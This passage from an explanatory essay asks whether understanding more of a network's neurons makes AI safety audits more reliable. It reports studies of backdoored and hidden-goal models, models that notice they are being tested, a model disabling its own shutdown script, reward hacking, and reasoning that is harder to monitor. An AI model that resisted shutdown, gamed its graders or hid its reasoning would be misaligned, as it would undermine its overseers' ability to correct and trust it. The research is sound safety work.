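Whether a higher percentage helps depends on where flaws tend to be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a network contains one dangerous neuron, and that raters always recognise it if they understand it. They check every neuron they understand and find nothing. The chance that the network is dangerous anyway is

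0.2 × u / (0.2 × u + 0.8)

where u is the chance that a dangerous neuron would be one that nobody understands.

| Understood share | Remaining risk if the flaw is equally likely to be in any neuron | Remaining risk if half of all flaws are in neurons nobody understands |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 8% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 11% |

The understood share is most useful in the middle column, where raising it from 65% to 99% cuts the risk by a factor of about 30, even though the list is still incomplete. In the last column, the same increase does not reduce the risk.

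There are reasons to expect something between the two. A neuron that is active only in very unusual situations is hard to understand because people have few examples to learn from, and testing could also miss a flaw that appears only in such situations. Developers could make matters worse by retraining a model until no readable neuron looks dangerous, because the training might move dangerous behaviour into neurons that people can't read instead of removing it.

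### Correct descriptions of harmless-looking parts

A description can be good enough to count towards the understood share and still be too imprecise for a safety check. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example involving the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three features all seem to be about blue, judging by the tokens they promote, but they differ on closer inspection, and one isn't specific to blue. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when they steered with it, so someone who picked a feature from its short description alone would often pick the wrong one.

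Even an exact description of a neuron may not reveal any danger. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032. Until then it behaves exactly as its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. A neuron that responds to dates would look harmless, because most such neurons are harmless.

The danger may also come from a combination of neurons. In Hilton's example, one neuron might check the president's name and two others might check other details, and the model might behave badly only if all three are active at once. All three could pass every test in the invented audit. An auditor who checked every combination would have to go through about 51 billion pairs of neurons, which would take more than 1,600 years at one pair per second, and there are far more sets of three.

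Researchers can start from a harmful output and trace it back to the neurons that contributed, as they do with circuits. But they have to think of the output first, so they lose the main advantage of a complete list. Combinations of neurons seem to matter in practice, since Shone and Dunlap found that even single facts are usually spread over many neurons.

### Failures too rare to sample

The three-neuron example also shows how understanding a network could help estimate the risk of a failure too rare to appear in testing. Suppose each neuron is active on one test input in 1,000, independently of the others. All three will then be active together on about one input in a billion. A tester who runs a million inputs will almost certainly never see this, but will see each neuron active about 1,000 times. Someone who knows how the three interact can work out the probability of the failure without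 observing it.

A tiny probability would be little reason to trust the model, because in 2032 all three neurons might be active on every input. Hilton's main reason for caring about tiny probabilities is that they can become large when the inputs change. A developer who could estimate them could choose between models before that happened. The developer could write documents set in 2032 and randomise the details that are hard to guess, such as the president's name. That might be enough for at least some of the documents to convince the model, so the developer wouldn't need to write a perfectly convincing one.

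Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested estimation methods on language models with one to four layers. The methods estimated how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token, such as "tree", which served as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. The researchers chose tokens that were the top prediction for fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs but more than about one in a billion. Each method could use only as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model about a billion times.

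The best method tested that used the model's internals split each sample's last hidden-layer vector into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 100,000 runs give ten billion combinations. The method did better than simple sampling but worse than importance sampling that favoured inputs likely to produce the rare token.

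So looking inside the model has not yet outperformed clever testing, even on very small models. But this was a weak test of the value of understanding, because the method used only the last hidden layer and didn't require anyone to know what any neuron does. Hilton hopes that later methods will make more use of the intermediate layers. The researchers have since moved to theory and simpler networks. They conjecture that anything people can estimate by random sampling can be estimated at least as well by analysing the network's structure.

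*Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, describes success as being able to explain why a model performs well in training and using that explanation to predict when it will stop performing well, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. The director estimates about a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, the director sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

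### Whether readable features are more useful

A higher percentage might also make a model safer in a more modest way, by giving researchers better tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but in early 2025 published negative results on practical tasks. In a test of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, the team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on new kinds of prompt than an ordinary probe trained on all the activations. Nanda and colleagues later wrote that this was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model.

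The team then gave SAEs a lower priority. Nanda and colleagues still consider them powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but think that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. They also regret having measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would be valuable, but they couldn't say what anyone could do with an error that was smaller but not zero. The same objection applies to the percentage of a network that humans understand, since nobody has shown what becomes possible at 80% that wasn't possible at 70%.

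Two studies from 2025 compared measures of SAE quality with usefulness more systematically. One of them, *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better scores on the usual proxies did not reliably improve practical performance. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, scored slightly worse on those proxies but was much better at representing separate concepts with separate features.

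*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compared the automated interpretability scores of 90 SAEs, trained on three language models, with how well each SAE's features steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.3. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers used only the features with the strongest effect on the model's predictions.

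This is fairly good evidence that a readability score is a poor guide to which SAE will steer best, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because steering is only one use of an SAE. An auditor who wants to know why a model did something may need a readable feature more than one that steers well.

### The turn to practical tasks

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team would measure its work by "proxy tasks", which researchers can test today and which resemble problems they expect with future models. Their main example came from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

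The researchers understood very little of the model. They derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. Their finding mattered for a real release decision, and it depended on one useful direction, not on the percentage of the model's units that people understood.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

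That method works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey, explaining Anthropic's similar change of course, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this continues, tools that read activations will become more valuable even if they don't improve.

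Not everyone accepts that practical tasks are the right test. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods need extra resources but must compete with methods that don't. The work that survives this competition may not be the work that produced the most understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement similarly doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. These are reasonable arguments for funding basic research, but they don't help someone deciding whether to rely on a model now, who needs evidence that the understanding makes some difference.

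### Looking for planted flaws

The most direct evidence comes from auditing exercises, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and other people try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it predicted would earn a high score from the programs that grade answers in training, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, using methods that included SAE features. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

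The exercise showed that auditors can uncover a hidden goal, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. A later study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues helps separate the effect of interpretability from that of access to the data. They used the activation-to-text method described earlier to give AI agents descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activations. These agents were better than the baselines at identifying what was wrong with the model, and could succeed even without its training data. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the same method revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

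In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap asked whether ordinary neurons, with no extra training, are good enough for this kind of work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons by the text that activates them, their automated descriptions and what they contribute to the output. The comparison with other tools came out as follows:

| Use | Result for neurons |
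|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering the model's behaviour | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing a model after further training | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |

The detection result shows that people can read neurons well enough to build something useful from them. It also shows that readability is a limited advantage, because anyone with labelled examples would usually do better with a classifier that nobody can read. Using neurons is most attractive when nobody has labelled examples, as with a kind of misuse that has only just appeared.

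For the auditing test, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model that had been trained further with the same neuron in the original. They looked for backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, and for emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They also looked for subliminal learning, where a model acquires a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. This comparison needs a trustworthy original, so it can't find flaws that were there before the further training.

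They also studied models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Nanda had made the same complaint in his interview with Wiblin and proposed renaming the field "knowledge suppression". The difference matters because someone with full control of a model can often undo the suppression. A developer who looked only at the model's lower test scores could easily conclude that it was safe to publish.

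In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction taken from a probe, but this worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The probe's direction came from an earlier Anthropic method for detecting models with backdoors, so a direction that helps detect a flaw may do little to remove it.

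### Finding problems without ruling them out

These results support a weaker link between understanding and safety than the one enumerative safety depends on. An auditor who finds one hidden goal has a good reason to stop a release, even without understanding the rest of the model, but one who finds nothing has learned much less. Nanda told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful, but that nobody should expect interpretability to be enough on its own.

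The introduction to that interview suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as developers also use other safeguards. Suppose a deceptive plan repeatedly involves one concept. If that concept is among the 90% that the tools can detect, they will catch it 90% of the time on its first appearance and 99.9% of the time within three, assuming the misses are independent. If it is among the other 10%, they will never catch it. The overall chance of detection therefore starts at 81% and rises to almost 90%, but it can't exceed 90% unless the tools can detect a larger share of the model's concepts.

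Companies already use partial understanding in this way. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* how Anthropic researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly, then look for the features that were active. They can use those features as probes to search other transcripts for the same problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn rewards in training, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be useful, but outsiders can check a probe's hits and misses fairly easily.

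### What to count instead

A measure aimed at safety could count the planted flaws that auditors find. Suppose the auditor in the invented audit prepares 20 versions of the network, ten with a planted flaw and ten without. One team uses the neuron descriptions and finds seven of the ten flaws. Another team can only talk to the versions and finds four. Each team also wrongly flags one version without a flaw. The descriptions then seem to have helped the first team find three more of the ten flaws.

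The clean models are necessary because a team that called every model flawed would otherwise get full marks. The second team is just as important, because without it the descriptions would get credit for flaws that anyone could have found by asking. But ten flaws are too few, because two equally good teams would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance.

The arithmetic of rare cases also applies to flaws, so a team that found all ten could still have a method that misses up to 26% of such flaws. To show with 95% confidence that the method misses no more than 5%, the team would have to find about 60 out of 60. That is a lot of work, but far less than examining 304,000 neurons, and it would measure something that matters to a person relying on the model.

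Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and researchers could become good at finding only the kind they plant. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such thoughts but fail against a model that deceives more subtly. One group should therefore plant the flaws and another should look for them, and the flaws should change from one exercise to the next.

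A second measure could count the failures that researchers predict before a test. They would write down what their account of the model's internals implies, such as which change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving a user, or on which inputs a safeguard will fail. People who have seen only the model's outputs would make their own predictions, and the difference between the two scores would show how much the internals added. In the shutdown investigation, researchers correctly predicted the effect of a clearer instruction without using the internals, so predictions made without them can be hard to beat. But this measure works for natural behaviour as well as planted flaws, and a vague description can't score well on it.

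Researchers could also use either measure to test whether the understood share itself matters. They could plant the same flaws in several networks whose understood shares range from, say, 40% to 90%, and give auditors the same time with each. If the auditors found more flaws in the better-understood networks, that would be a reason to expect better audits when the percentage is higher.
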